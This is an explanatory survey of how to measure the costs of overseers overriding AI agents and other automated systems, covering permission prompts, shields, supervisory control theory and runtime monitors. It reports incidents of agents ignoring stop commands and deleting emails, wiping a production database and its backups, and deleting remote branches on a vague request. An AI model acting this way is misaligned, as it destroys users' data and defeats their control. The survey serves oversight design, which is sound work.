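# How to measure the cost of interventions when an overseer overrides an agent

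## What an override is and what it can cost

An override is any act by an overseer that changes what an agent would otherwise have done. The agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as an autopilot, a warehouse robot, or a language model that writes and runs code. The overseer is the person, program or model that watches the agent and can step in. The proposed action is what the agent would do next if the overseer did nothing. Means of overriding range from crude ones, such as the emergency stop button on a machine, to finer ones, such as the permission prompt in a coding tool.

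People install overseers to prevent harm, but an override also causes some loss, and anyone choosing between two overseers needs a way to measure it. Researchers in control theory, machine learning and runtime enforcement (checking software against rules while it runs) have each developed measures, which can give different results for the same override.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines (local) and others on a server the team shares (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, now has an automatic overseer that would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was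 irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

### The forms of override

The simplest response is to block the delete command so that it never runs. In Claude Code, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path. The agent might then list the branches and ask which ones the user wants to delete.

The overseer can instead replace the action. Anthropic's documentation describes hooks, small programs users attach to Claude Code that can rewrite a command before it runs. A hook could change the remote deletion to a local one, or to a command that only lists the branches. If the user did want the remote branches deleted, the replacement does the wrong thing. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules that constrain language model agents, distinguishes a replacement the rule's author fixed in advance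 from a correction the agent works out when it learns that it is about to break a rule.

Asking a human suspends the deletion until somebody answers. If the user says yes, the agent deletes the branches as it proposed, and the only harm is the delay and the interruption. In a handover, the user takes control, inspects the branches one by one, deletes the dead ones and gives control back. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, provides for both. It also has a "review-only" mode in which a person inspects actions after they have run, which is not an override by itself.

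Warnings are harder to classify. The overseer adds a note to the text that the model reads before its next step, for example that two colleagues updated these branches this week. The agent may then drop the deletion, narrow it or go ahead unchanged. The warning counts as an override only if the agent drops or narrows the deletion, so counting every warning can overstate the number of overrides.

Rollback lets the action run and then tries to reverse it. Claude Code can rewind a session, but according to Anthropic's documentation the rewind undoes only edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. It would not bring back a branch deleted on a server, which somebody would have to restore from another copy, if one existed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and also found that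 an action can be undone only if it left intact whatever the reversal needs. In one case, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

Last, the overseer can stop the agent altogether. This saves the branches but also halts the rest of the session's work. Claude Code does this only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, when it turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A stop must also arrive in time. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that kept deleting emails from a Gmail inbox despite repeated stop commands. By the time its owner reached a computer and killed the process, more than 200 emails were gone. Another agent erased a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A stop may also go unused if it is hard to recover from. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability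 as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, observes that when restarting is slow, people avoid the emergency button and let a doubtful process run. Herrmann proposes a temporary interruption, after which the automatic system resumes.

### Five costs

Some of the cost exists before the agent has proposed anything. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists a rule called "Restrict deletions", which allows only users with bypass permissions to delete matching branches. When a team turns it on, an agent without those permissions loses the ability to delete those branches, including ones no longer in use, even if it never tries to. Measures of permissiveness capture this loss by describing how much of the agent's possible behaviour the overseer allows.

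An agent that never goes near a branch loses nothing in practice from that rule. Interference is how often and how far the overseer changes the agent's actual behaviour. Its simplest measure is the intervention rate, the number of overrides divided by a stated unit such as actions, sessions or miles. Measuring how far behaviour moved requires a log of both the proposed action and the one that ran. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* specifies such a log, which also records the reason for each intervention.

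The third cost is lost task value, which can't be inferred from how much the override changes the agent's behaviour. Sparing one branch out of forty barely alters the command, but that branch could be the one the user most wanted deleted. Lost task value is instead measured by whether the agent finished, how good the work was, and how long it took. Anthropic says a mistaken block in Claude Code leads to a single retry, since the agent usually finds another path. That is plausible for a coding agent with many ways to reach the same goal, but less so for our user if the remote branches really were the target, because every way of deleting them will be refused until the user gives clearer instructions.

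The fourth cost is human time and attention. Analysts can count prompts or minutes, or measure how long the agent works between interruptions. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions when an automatic overseer makes the decisions than it did under the previous default. Vorwerck also calls reviewing every command a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Minutes do not measure effort, however. Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they demand of the person. Pausing or rejecting demands the least, followed by taking over or editing, then changing a threshold or rule, and then experiments and changes whose effects appear only later or reach other processes. Herrmann based the ranking on a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on users.

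The fifth cost is that interventions can change how the person and the agent behave later. A person who has answered fifty prompts gives the next one less thought. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An unnecessary question about a dead branch can therefore make the person less careful when asked about a live one an hour later. Herrmann points out that recorded interventions can also serve as training examples for the agent, which helps if the interventions were right. But an agent retrained on many mistaken blocks could learn to leave branches alone even when a user names them. Detecting these effects requires repeated measurements, such as the share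 of dangerous commands caught at each stage of a session or the agent's performance before and after retraining.

### False blocks and missed harms

A false block is an override of an action that would have done no harm. A missed harm is a harmful action that the overseer lets through. The table below shows these two errors and the two correct decisions, using the branches as an example.

| | Overseer overrides | Overseer lets the action run |
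|---|---|---|
| Action would have done harm | Prevented harm: a colleague's only copy of unfinished work stays on the server | Missed harm: the colleague's work disappears |
| Action would have done no harm | False block: dead branches remain and the user has to ask again | Undisturbed work: the dead branches go |

Published error rates are usually calculated separately for benign and dangerous actions. Anthropic, for example, defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of benign actions that its overseer blocks, and the false-negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions it lets through. A user instead experiences the blocks, and the fraction of blocks that are false can be very different from the false-positive rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 benign actions and 10 dangerous ones, and the overseer blocks 20 of the benign actions and 9 of the dangerous ones. Its false-positive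 rate is only 2%, but 20 of the 29 blocks, or 69%, were false. Dangerous actions are rare in most work, so even an accurate overseer can be wrong in most of its overrides.

The word "harm" is also ambiguous. The table sorts actions by what would have followed, but an overseer has to decide beforehand, from what it can know. Blocking a vague, irreversible deletion may be the right decision even if every branch on the list turns out to be dead and the block is therefore classed as false. Two evaluators of the same log can disagree simply because one grades the decision and the other grades the outcome.

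### The outcome that nobody observes

Grading an override by its outcome is difficult because the row in which a blocked action belongs depends on what would have happened if the action had gone ahead. The benefit of an override is the harm it prevents, and its cost is the value it prevents. Each is a difference between what happens with the override and what would happen without it, and only one of these takes place.

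In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare how well off a person is after an action with how well off the same person would have been under a default action. They define a shortfall as harm and a surplus as benefit, so the average effect of the action equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, 30 points more than without treatment. The first treatment harms no one, but the second, of all patients, saves 40% who would have died and kills 10% who would have lived.

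The same thing can happen when the treatment is an override and the default is to let the agent continue. Two overseers may raise an agent's success rate by the same amount while one of them ruins runs that were going well. The average doesn't show this difference, and outcome data alone generally can't either, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Richens and colleagues therefore need a causal model, an explicit account of how actions produce outcomes, to infer the outcome that wasn't observed.

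An ordinary log is also biased because it can reveal harm only from actions that ran. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates the problem with loans. When a loan officer approves an application, the lender later learns whether the borrower repaid, but a refused application leaves no repayment record. Similarly, if the deletion runs, a colleague may complain about lost work, which reveals the missed harm. If the overseer blocks it, the log doesn't show whether anyone would have cared. The two errors also affect different people. Bad loans hurt the lender and wrongful refusals hurt the applicant, much as a missed harm here falls on the colleague and a false block on the user.

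D'Amour, explaining a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows how to calculate how much the missing outcomes of blocked actions matter. If a more lenient overseer replaced the current one, the analyst would have no outcomes for the actions that the current overseer blocked and the new one would allow. The analyst can only compare the overseers twice, first assuming that all of those actions would have been harmful and then that all would have been harmless. The two answers differ by (1 + *c*) times the share of such actions, where *c* is how bad a false block is relative to a missed harm. If they make up 4% of all actions and *c* is one half, the gap is 0.06, equivalent to six missed harms per hundred actions. A gap that size could easily obscure the real difference between the overseers.

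Randomizing which calls get reviewed separates the effect of review from the riskiness of the calls. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used a virtual coin toss each time an agent proposed to use a tool. On heads, a second model reviewed the call and could approve it, replace it or ask for more information. On tails, the call ran directly. Because the toss doesn't depend on how risky a call looks, the reviewed and unreviewed calls are alike on average, and the difference in final results is the effect of review. At a given moment, this effect is an intervention advantage, which is the expected value if the overseer intervenes now minus the expected value if it lets the agent continue. It depends on what the overseer does afterwards, so adding up the values of single reviews doesn't give the value of reviewing every deletion. The experiment also randomizes reviews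 rather than overrides, so the estimate averages over calls that the reviewer approved unchanged as well as those it overrode.

### What theory, experiments and field records can show

Theoretical work on overrides uses a few terms. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action in a given situation, and it may involve chance. For a language model agent, the policy is the model together with its instructions and tools. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next. A robot's state may be a list of positions and speeds. In the branch example, the state would include which branches exist, who has copies and who still needs them, and the overseer cannot see most of this.

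A formal safety rule requires that some bad event never occur, and is precise enough for a program to check. For example, a rule might require that no command delete a remote branch the user has not named. *Soteria* (2026), a system for language model agents, adds each proposed tool call to the record of earlier calls, checks the extended record against its safety rules, and blocks the call if any rule fails. At the end of the task, it separately checks that the agent did everything it was obliged to do. This second check matters because an agent can satisfy a rule about bad events by doing nothing.

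Given a policy, a set of states and a rule, theorists can prove things about every possible run, including runs that no tester would think of. They can prove that an overseer never lets a violation through, or that no other overseer enforcing the same rule would forbid less. The proof covers only the states in the model and the rule as written, so it doesn't account for an afternoon the user loses to an override unless the model includes that loss.

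Controlled experiments can supply the missing comparison, by running the same task with and without the overseer or by randomising as Sawarni and colleagues did. They can also show which interventions produce a cost or benefit. When GPT-5 nano, a small model, carried out tasks on a simulated phone, reviewing calls that construct a timestamp raised the task score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). Across all time and calculation tools, the estimate was 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. But the experimenters choose the tasks, and Sawarni and colleagues warn that theirs may be too easy for the strongest agents. Experiments can also miss later consequences, since a test repository can show that a branch is gone but not how its loss affects a colleague who needs it a month later.

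Field records cover real work, real users and harms that no experimenter would be allowed to cause. They are the best evidence on how often overrides happen in real use, but weak evidence on the cost of those overrides. Wang and colleagues were studying failures, so they excluded incidents without an actual failure or harm. They also caution that their counts reflect what people reported publicly, not how common each failure is. A needless block that delayed somebody by ten minutes is unlikely to reach a public database.

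Comparisons between groups of users have a different weakness, which is that the groups may be doing different work. Among Claude Code sessions that a safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm more than twice as often where people approved actions by hand as where the automatic overseer decided. But users can choose between the two, and Vorwerck quotes an engineer who goes back to checking each command personally when the work touches production infrastructure. If many others do the same, the manual sessions contain more dangerous work, which explains part of the difference in harm.

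## Measuring which actions an overseer forbids

Supervisory control theory, which the engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published in 1987, describes exactly how much of the agent's possible behaviour an overseer allows, which is called permissiveness. The theory treats a factory, a vehicle or a computer network as a system that changes state when events occur, such as a machine starting a job or breaking down. A history is a list of events in the order they happened.

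The overseer in this theory can only disable events. After each history, it determines which events may come next but does not choose among them. There are some events it cannot disable. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), give the examples of a machine breaking down and a communication channel losing a packet.

### When there is one most permissive overseer

Let *L* be the set of histories that are possible without an overseer, and *K* the set that remains possible with one. An overseer can produce *K* only if *K* is controllable, which means that if a history *s* is in *K* and an event *u* that the overseer cannot disable could come next, then the history *su* is also in *K*. Otherwise, the overseer would have to prevent an event it cannot disable. In symbols, *K*Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*, where Σ<sub>u</sub> is the set of events that the overseer cannot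 disable.

If two overseers both meet this condition and enforce the safety rule, so does a combined overseer that allows every history either of them allows. Any history *s* in the combined set comes from one of the two original sets, and that set already contains every continuation *su* that nobody can prevent. The combined set therefore contains those continuations too, which makes it controllable. Combining all the acceptable overseers in this way gives a single largest set, which contains every history that any of them allows. Ramadge and Wonham call this set the supremal controllable sublanguage (a "language" is a set of histories). An engineer can therefore find the most permissive overseer without deciding whether one action matters more than another.

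Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, compute the set by starting with everything the rule permits and repeatedly removing whatever the overseer cannot guarantee. Komenda, Lin and van Schuppen (2019), in *A Uniform Approach to Maximal Permissiveness in Modular Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, give a version that works on states. It removes every state that can lead to a forbidden state through events nobody can disable, then disables the events that lead into the removed states.

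The four-state printer in Cai's *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2024), a textbook, is small enough to prune by hand.

| State | Event | Next state | Can the overseer disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Start | Working | Yes |
| Working | Finish | Idle | No |
| Working | Manual stop | Idle | Yes |
| Working | Breakdown | Broken | No |
| Broken | Fix | Idle | Yes |
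| Broken | Sell | Sold | Yes |

If the rule is that nobody may sell the printer, the forbidden state is "Sold". The printer can enter that state only through a sale, which the overseer can disable, so the most permissive overseer disables only the sale.

If the printer must never break, the forbidden state is "Broken". A breakdown, which no overseer can disable, takes the printer from "Working" to "Broken", so "Working" must be forbidden too. The start event is the only way into "Working", so even the most permissive overseer disables it, and the printer stays idle forever.

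Computation grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of machines working side by side. Ten of these four-state printers have 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, joint states.

Knowing that an overseer is the most permissive overall also tells us little about who gets the freedom. Ramadge and Wonham put a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where the overseer can close every door but one. The two animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The most permissive overseer lets either animal leave its room first, then shuts the other one in. If the cat leaves first, it can roam the rest of the maze while the mouse stays shut in.

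Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, also let the overseer force one event before another can happen, and prove that a single most permissive overseer still exists. If the printer's overseer could force a manual stop, it could allow the start under the no-breakdown rule, provided that it stopped every job immediately. This overseer counts as far more permissive than the one that disables the start, because the printer can start and stop any number of times, but the printer never finishes a job under either overseer.

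### When the overseer cannot see everything

An overseer can act only on what it observes. Suppose a coding agent can edit or delete a branch, but must never delete a branch it has edited. The overseer can block either action, but can't see when the agent makes an edit. If it could see edits, it would allow both actions at first and block deletion after the first edit. Since it can't, it must apply the same permissions before and after an edit. It can therefore allow editing or deletion, but not both, because the agent could then break the rule.

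Each of these overseers is maximal because it can't allow anything more without risking a violation, yet neither allows everything the other does. Komenda and colleagues note that this is generally the case under partial observation. The argument for a single best overseer fails because combining two safe overseers can produce an unsafe one. Here, an overseer can safely allow deletion if it forbids edits, but the combined overseer allows both.

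Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, restore a unique answer by making the condition stricter. They fix a reference set of histories in advance. An overseer may allow an event after one history only if it also allows the event after every history in the reference set that looks the same and after which the event could occur. This applies even to histories the overseer would prevent. Because the reference set is the same for every candidate, combining two that pass gives another that passes, so a largest one exists.

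The extra strictness excludes some workable overseers. In the branch example, the reference set includes the history in which the agent has already edited. Deletion would break the rule there, so it fails the test even when the overseer forbids all edits. Only the overseer that allows edits passes the test, which doesn't help a user who wanted the branch deleted. However, Cai and colleagues show that their condition generally allows more than normality, an older condition under which an overseer cannot disable any event it cannot observe.

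### Goals that the agent must eventually reach

The rules so far all require that something bad never happens. People usually also want something good to happen, such as the agent finishing its task. The difference between these two requirements is easiest to see in a game where a controller and its environment take turns moving through a graph of positions. A strategy in this game may permit several moves from the same position, so it can represent the actions an overseer allows an agent.

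In a safety game, the controller wins if play never enters a bad position. In *Permissive strategies* (2002), Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz solve the game by starting with the set of all positions that are not bad and repeatedly removing positions from it. They remove a position if it is the controller's turn and every move leaves the set, or if it is the environment's turn and any move leaves the set. When no more positions can be removed, the most permissive winning strategy allows every move that stays in the set. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives a running time proportional to the number of moves in the graph.

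Suppose a robot may drive laps around a warehouse but must eventually go to its charger. A strategy that allows ten laps and then requires charging wins, but one that allows eleven also wins and is more permissive. Any limit can be raised in this way, but with no limit the robot may drive laps forever and never charge. This game therefore has no most permissive winning strategy. Safety games do have one, and Bernet and colleagues prove that any game that has one is essentially a safety game.

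They propose a more modest target, a strategy that allows at least everything allowed by any winning strategy that chooses from the current position alone, without memory. A strategy that meets this target always exists, although it may need memory itself and is not unique. To find one, they add counters to the game and treat an overflowing counter as a bad position. This turns the problem back into a safety game, which may be exponentially larger than the original game.

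A deadline has a similar effect. "Reach the charger within 100 moves" is a safety rule, because a violation happens at a definite moment, and a most permissive overseer exists for it. But someone has to choose the deadline, and how much the overseer allows depends on that choice.

### Shields and filters that allow every safe action

A shield is an overseer that a program builds automatically from a formal safety rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields for agents that learn by trial and error. At every step the shield gives the agent a list of all the safe actions, and the agent picks one. (In another version, the shield corrects an action after the agent has proposed it.)

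One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The agent tries to save energy, while the shield enforces these rules. Alshiekh and colleagues turned the rules and the known facts about the tank into a safety game with 602 states and solved it. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would fill the tank to 100.

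Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to its model of the tank. The shield has to forbid any action that could cause a violation in some tank that fits the model. If the actual tank's inlet never delivered more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve would be safe up to 96 litres, but the shield would still forbid it at 94, 95 and 96. With a more precise model, the same rule would allow more actions. An agent that picks from the shield's list of allowed actions never proposes a forbidden one, so an analyst would find no overrides in the log, however short the list was.

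Reachability analysis finds the same kind of boundary for continuous motion, such as that of a car or a drone. Engineers compute the set of positions and speeds from which the machine can still avoid a collision, even under the worst disturbance they assume. A safety filter then leaves every command alone inside this set and takes over only at its edge, so engineers call it "least restrictive". Other filters make the smallest change to a command that keeps it safe. Consider a car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, so the filter brakes as hard as it can once the wall is 40 metres away. If the engineers assume a wet road and halve the braking power, the filter takes over at 80 metres. The term "least restrictive" describes only when the filter acts, and full braking at the last possible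 moment is about as violent as an override can be.

Neither method ensures that the agent ever reaches a goal. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that does, for agents that choose actions at random from a probability distribution. The shield gives unsafe actions a probability of zero. For each action that leads towards a goal, it counts how often the agent could have taken the action but didn't, multiplies the count by an enforcement parameter γ, and adds the result to the action's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and drops any action whose probability is at or below a chosen threshold. Users can change γ while the agent runs, for example when a battery gets low.

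Suppose that a robot turns towards its charger at a junction with a probability of 1%, and has driven past ten times without turning. The probability of turning rises to 0.51/1.5, or 34%, if γ is 0.05, and to 5.01/6, or about 84%, if γ is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5%, the robot is certain to turn after 394 missed opportunities when γ is 0.5, and after 3,940 when γ is 0.05.

Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough γ and threshold keep the agent's behaviour over any fixed number of steps as close as the user likes to its unshielded behaviour, as long as that behaviour is compatible with the goal. This delays reaching the goal, as with the robot that could always drive one more lap. The guarantee excludes unsafe actions, whose probability stays at zero at every setting. A gentle shield and a forceful one would therefore have the same list of permanently forbidden actions, so permissiveness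 in this sense can't distinguish them.

### Turning permissiveness into a number

Comparing sets of allowed behaviour often gives no ranking, as with the two overseers of the coding agent, one of which allows edits and the other deletion. A numerical score avoids this problem because any two numbers can be compared. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) gives every move a weight, which a strategy incurs as a penalty whenever it blocks that move. The strategy's score is its average penalty per step over the long run, and a lower score means it is more permissive.

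With this score, a most permissive strategy exists even for goals that the agent must keep reaching, though the strategy can be a little odd. For example, suppose a robot must repeatedly return to its charger, and its overseer incurs a penalty of 1 each time it blocks another lap. The overseer could allow ten laps before the first charge, a hundred before the second, a thousand before the third and so on. Its average penalty then tends towards zero, the best possible score, while the robot charges more and more rarely. No overseer with a fixed limit on laps between charges can match that score.

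*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) extends penalties to systems that involve chance. In the simpler version of its measure, the total penalty is the sum of ψ(*s*,*a*) × *p*(*s*,*a*) over all states and actions, where ψ(*s*,*a*) is the penalty for forbidding action *a* in state *s* and *p*(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the overseer forbids it. The aim is to find the overseer with the lowest total penalty among those that guarantee a stated requirement, whichever of the allowed actions the agent picks.

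In one example, a robot moves between four locations, and a second robot sometimes gets in its way when it heads east. The first robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5, so the overseer can leave both routes open and has to forbid only one action, going north from one of the locations. With a penalty of 1 for each forbidden action, the total penalty is 1. If the requirement is relaxed to 16 moves, the overseer can allow the northward move too, and the total falls to 0. The total therefore depends heavily on how demanding the requirement is.

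Finding the best overseer is much harder here than in a safety game. Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. In a safety game, a move is safe or unsafe whatever else the overseer allows. When the limit is on the average number of moves, allowing one detour can leave too little room under the limit for another. In practice, Dräger and colleagues use standard optimisation software, which finds a series of valid overseers, each more permissive than the last. A user can stop the search early and take the best one so far.

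They also show that an overseer can lower its expected penalty by forbidding actions at random. Suppose an agent chooses once between a useful action worth 1 and a useless action worth 0. The overseer must guarantee an expected value of at least 0.5, and incurs a penalty of 1 for forbidding the useless action. An overseer with fixed permissions has to forbid it, so its penalty is 1. An overseer that tosses a fair coin and forbids it only on heads still guarantees 0.5, and its expected penalty is 0.5. This works because the requirement applies to the average value. If the rule were that the agent must never take a certain action, allowing the action on tails would break the rule half the time.

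### Where the weights come from

A count of forbidden actions does not measure how much each prohibition affects the agent's work. With equal penalties, the two rules for the printer both score 1 because each disables one action. But the overseer that prevents a sale leaves the printer working normally, while the one that prevents breakdowns stops it from ever printing.

A high score can be just as misleading. Suppose a coding agent can choose among 1,001 commands but needs only one for its task. An overseer that forbids the other 1,000 scores 1,000 without hindering the task, while one that forbids only the necessary command scores 1 and prevents the agent from completing it.

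Dräger and colleagues have a second version of the measure that helps in some cases. It adds up the penalties the agent would meet as it acts, so an action forbidden in a state that the agent can't reach adds nothing. For example, a ban on deleting production databases would add nothing for an agent with no access to production. This version doesn't help with the 1,001 commands, because they are all available in the same state and the measure still contains no information about which of them the agent wants.

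The penalties need not be equal. Dräger and colleagues intend the person who builds the model to set higher penalties for more important actions, and to use the totals only to rank overseers, since the numbers need not mean anything in themselves. A penalty of 1,001 for the necessary command would put the two overseers in the right order. This is a reasonable answer, but the difficulty is then in choosing the penalties.

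The system's designer can choose the weights by judgement, which may be good enough for a printer with four actions that people can forbid. Weights can also come from records of how often agents use each action, but an agent may need a command only once and be unable to finish without it. Records made under an earlier overseer also understate how often agents would otherwise use the actions that overseer blocked. A more direct approach is to forbid each action in turn and measure how much task value is lost. The penalties then only record the results of those experiments.

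Weights can mislead even when they come from perfect experiments, because the penalty for forbidding several actions is the sum of their weights, and the actual loss often differs from that sum. Suppose an agent has two commands for deleting a branch. If the overseer forbids either one, the agent uses the other and loses nothing, so the experiments give each command a weight of zero. If the overseer forbids both, the task fails, but the total penalty is still zero. No pair of weights gives the right penalty in all three cases. Coding agents often have substitutes like these.

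Dräger and colleagues' method can avoid this if the task is put into the requirement instead of the penalties. The overseer must then allow only actions that guarantee a certain level of success, so it could not forbid both commands. But the guarantee has to hold for every agent that obeys the overseer, including one that always picks the least helpful action allowed, so the overseer may have to forbid detours that a capable agent would have used well. The method also needs a model of the task that specifies what each action leads to and what it is worth. An engineer can write one for a printer or a warehouse robot. But a language model agent with access to a command line has no finite list of actions, and its score would depend on whether the analyst counted tools, commands or individual arguments.

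## Measuring how often and how far an overseer changes actions

A log of proposed and actual actions is enough to measure interference, even when the agent has infinitely many possible actions. An analyst can use the log to calculate how often the two differ, by how much and for how long. An overseer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Halting a run or editing it

The earliest formal work addressed the yes-or-no question of whether the overseer ever disturbs a run that was already fine. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that check each step a program is about to take. Their only intervention is to halt the program if the step would break a rule. One of Schneider's rules forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor records whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halts the program at the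 first attempt to send.

Schneider proves that monitors that work by halting a program can enforce only safety rules. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary still enforces the original rule, even if it halts many harmless runs. Halting can also cause harm. For example, one of Schneider's rules requires a seller who has taken a payment to do nothing except deliver the service. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing something else, but if it halts the seller's program, the customer has paid and gets nothing.

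Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors finer powers. An edit automaton reads a program's proposed actions one at a time and outputs the actions that will run. It can pass an action on, suppress it, insert others or halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues require two things of any monitor:

- **Soundness:** every run that the monitor outputs obeys the rule.
- **Transparency:** if the proposed run already obeys the rule, the monitor preserves its meaning.

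A monitor that suppresses everything is sound, but it isn't transparent.

How much an edit automaton can enforce depends on what "preserves its meaning" requires. In the strict version, each action of a good run must go through before the monitor reads the next one. If the program may also propose actions in any order, an edit automaton's extra powers don't help, and it can enforce only safety rules, just like a monitor that can only halt the program. In the looser version, the output only has to be equivalent to the proposed run. An edit automaton can then enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished run. It holds back actions until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them all. For example, if customers at a market must pay for the apples they take, the monitor can hold back "take one apple" until the payment arrives, then release both.

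This method rarely suits a coding agent, which usually needs the result of one command before it can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues say the strict version is often right for interactive programs for the same reason. An overseer could still hold back an action whose result the agent doesn't need, such as sending an email.

Transparency also applies only to runs that obey the rule. When a run breaks the rule, the monitor's output must obey it but need not resemble what the program proposed. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, show how differently two monitors can treat such a run. They compared two edit automata for the apple market, one that Ligatti and colleagues had drawn by hand and one built by following their general proof. Both let a customer pay for an apple and take it. In another run, a customer takes one apple, browses without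 paying, then pays for two apples and takes them. The hand-drawn automaton issues a warning and completes the sale of the two apples. The other automaton outputs nothing, because the run as a whole never becomes valid.

An overseer of this kind could discard an hour of legitimate work because of one bad step at the start and still be sound and transparent. Telling these two automata apart requires measuring how far the output is from what the program proposed.

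### Limiting how long a correction lasts

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) developed such a measure for hardware controllers. A hardware controller produces an output at every time step, so its overseer, called a shield, can't halt it or hold the output back, and must immediately pass on the output or replace it.

Their main example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, each with a light that is red or green. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also be red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other. The controller may use car sensors, timers and elaborate methods for keeping traffic moving, but the shield needs only these three rules.

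Bloem and colleagues define an output distance between what the controller proposes and what the shield outputs. It starts at zero and grows only at steps where the two differ. A second distance measures how badly the controller's own outputs break the rules. An optimal shield keeps the first distance no larger than the second, so it can't change anything until a violation is unavoidable, because until then the controller might still finish without breaking a rule.

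The shield they built measures distance on a very coarse scale. When the controller commits a violation, a *k*-stabilising shield may deviate for at most *k* consecutive steps, including the current one. Deviations within this period add nothing to the distance, and a deviation at any other time makes it infinite. The scale therefore limits how long a correction lasts but does not count how many lights it changes.

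If the controller commits a second violation before the recovery period ends, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that violations are rare. If a controller makes errors in bursts, the limit could disappear after the first burst. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the recovery period at each violation. A shield with *k* = 1 never enters the fail-safe mode.

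To test the traffic shield, they planted two bugs in a controller. In a rare case, the first bug switched green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield made both lights red for one step, then let the controller's green light for the highway through. It could legally have kept the farm road green for another step, but it would then have had to deviate again at the next step, when the controller would still have been showing green for the highway. The second bug left the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield turned it red. Each bug caused one step of deviation.

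The program that builds the shields took a fraction of a second for the traffic lights. Bloem and colleagues also tried it on nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. Six of the shields took between 0.1 and 242 seconds to build and needed a *k* of 1 or 2. The other three were unfinished after an hour. For some rules, no finite *k* is enough. Suppose a controller must follow one of two output patterns forever, but its first output fits neither. The shield must pick a pattern before the controller settles on one. If the controller then follows the other pattern, the shield must deviate at every step from then on, even though the controller made only one mistake.

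The arbiter also shows that the length of a deviation can be a poor measure of its cost. A planted bug made the arbiter start a new transfer one step before the previous one had finished. The shield blocked the start signal, deviating for one step. But the arbiter carried on as if the transfer had begun, so it sent no new start signal for the next three steps, although the connection was free. The log would show one override lasting one step, a third as long as the delay that followed.

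### Giving each override a price

A safety rule determines when a shield has to act, but many goals don't set a point at which to intervene, because failure builds up gradually. For example, keeping a traffic light red for another minute lengthens the queue without breaking any rule, so the overseer needs a way to decide whether a shorter queue is worth an override.

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020), the shield minimises the long-run average of

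γ × performance cost + (1 − γ) × interference cost,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each cost. At a road junction, the performance cost is the difference between the longest queue on the north and south roads and the longest queue on the east and west roads. The interference cost is a fixed charge for each step at which the shield changes the controller's choice of light.

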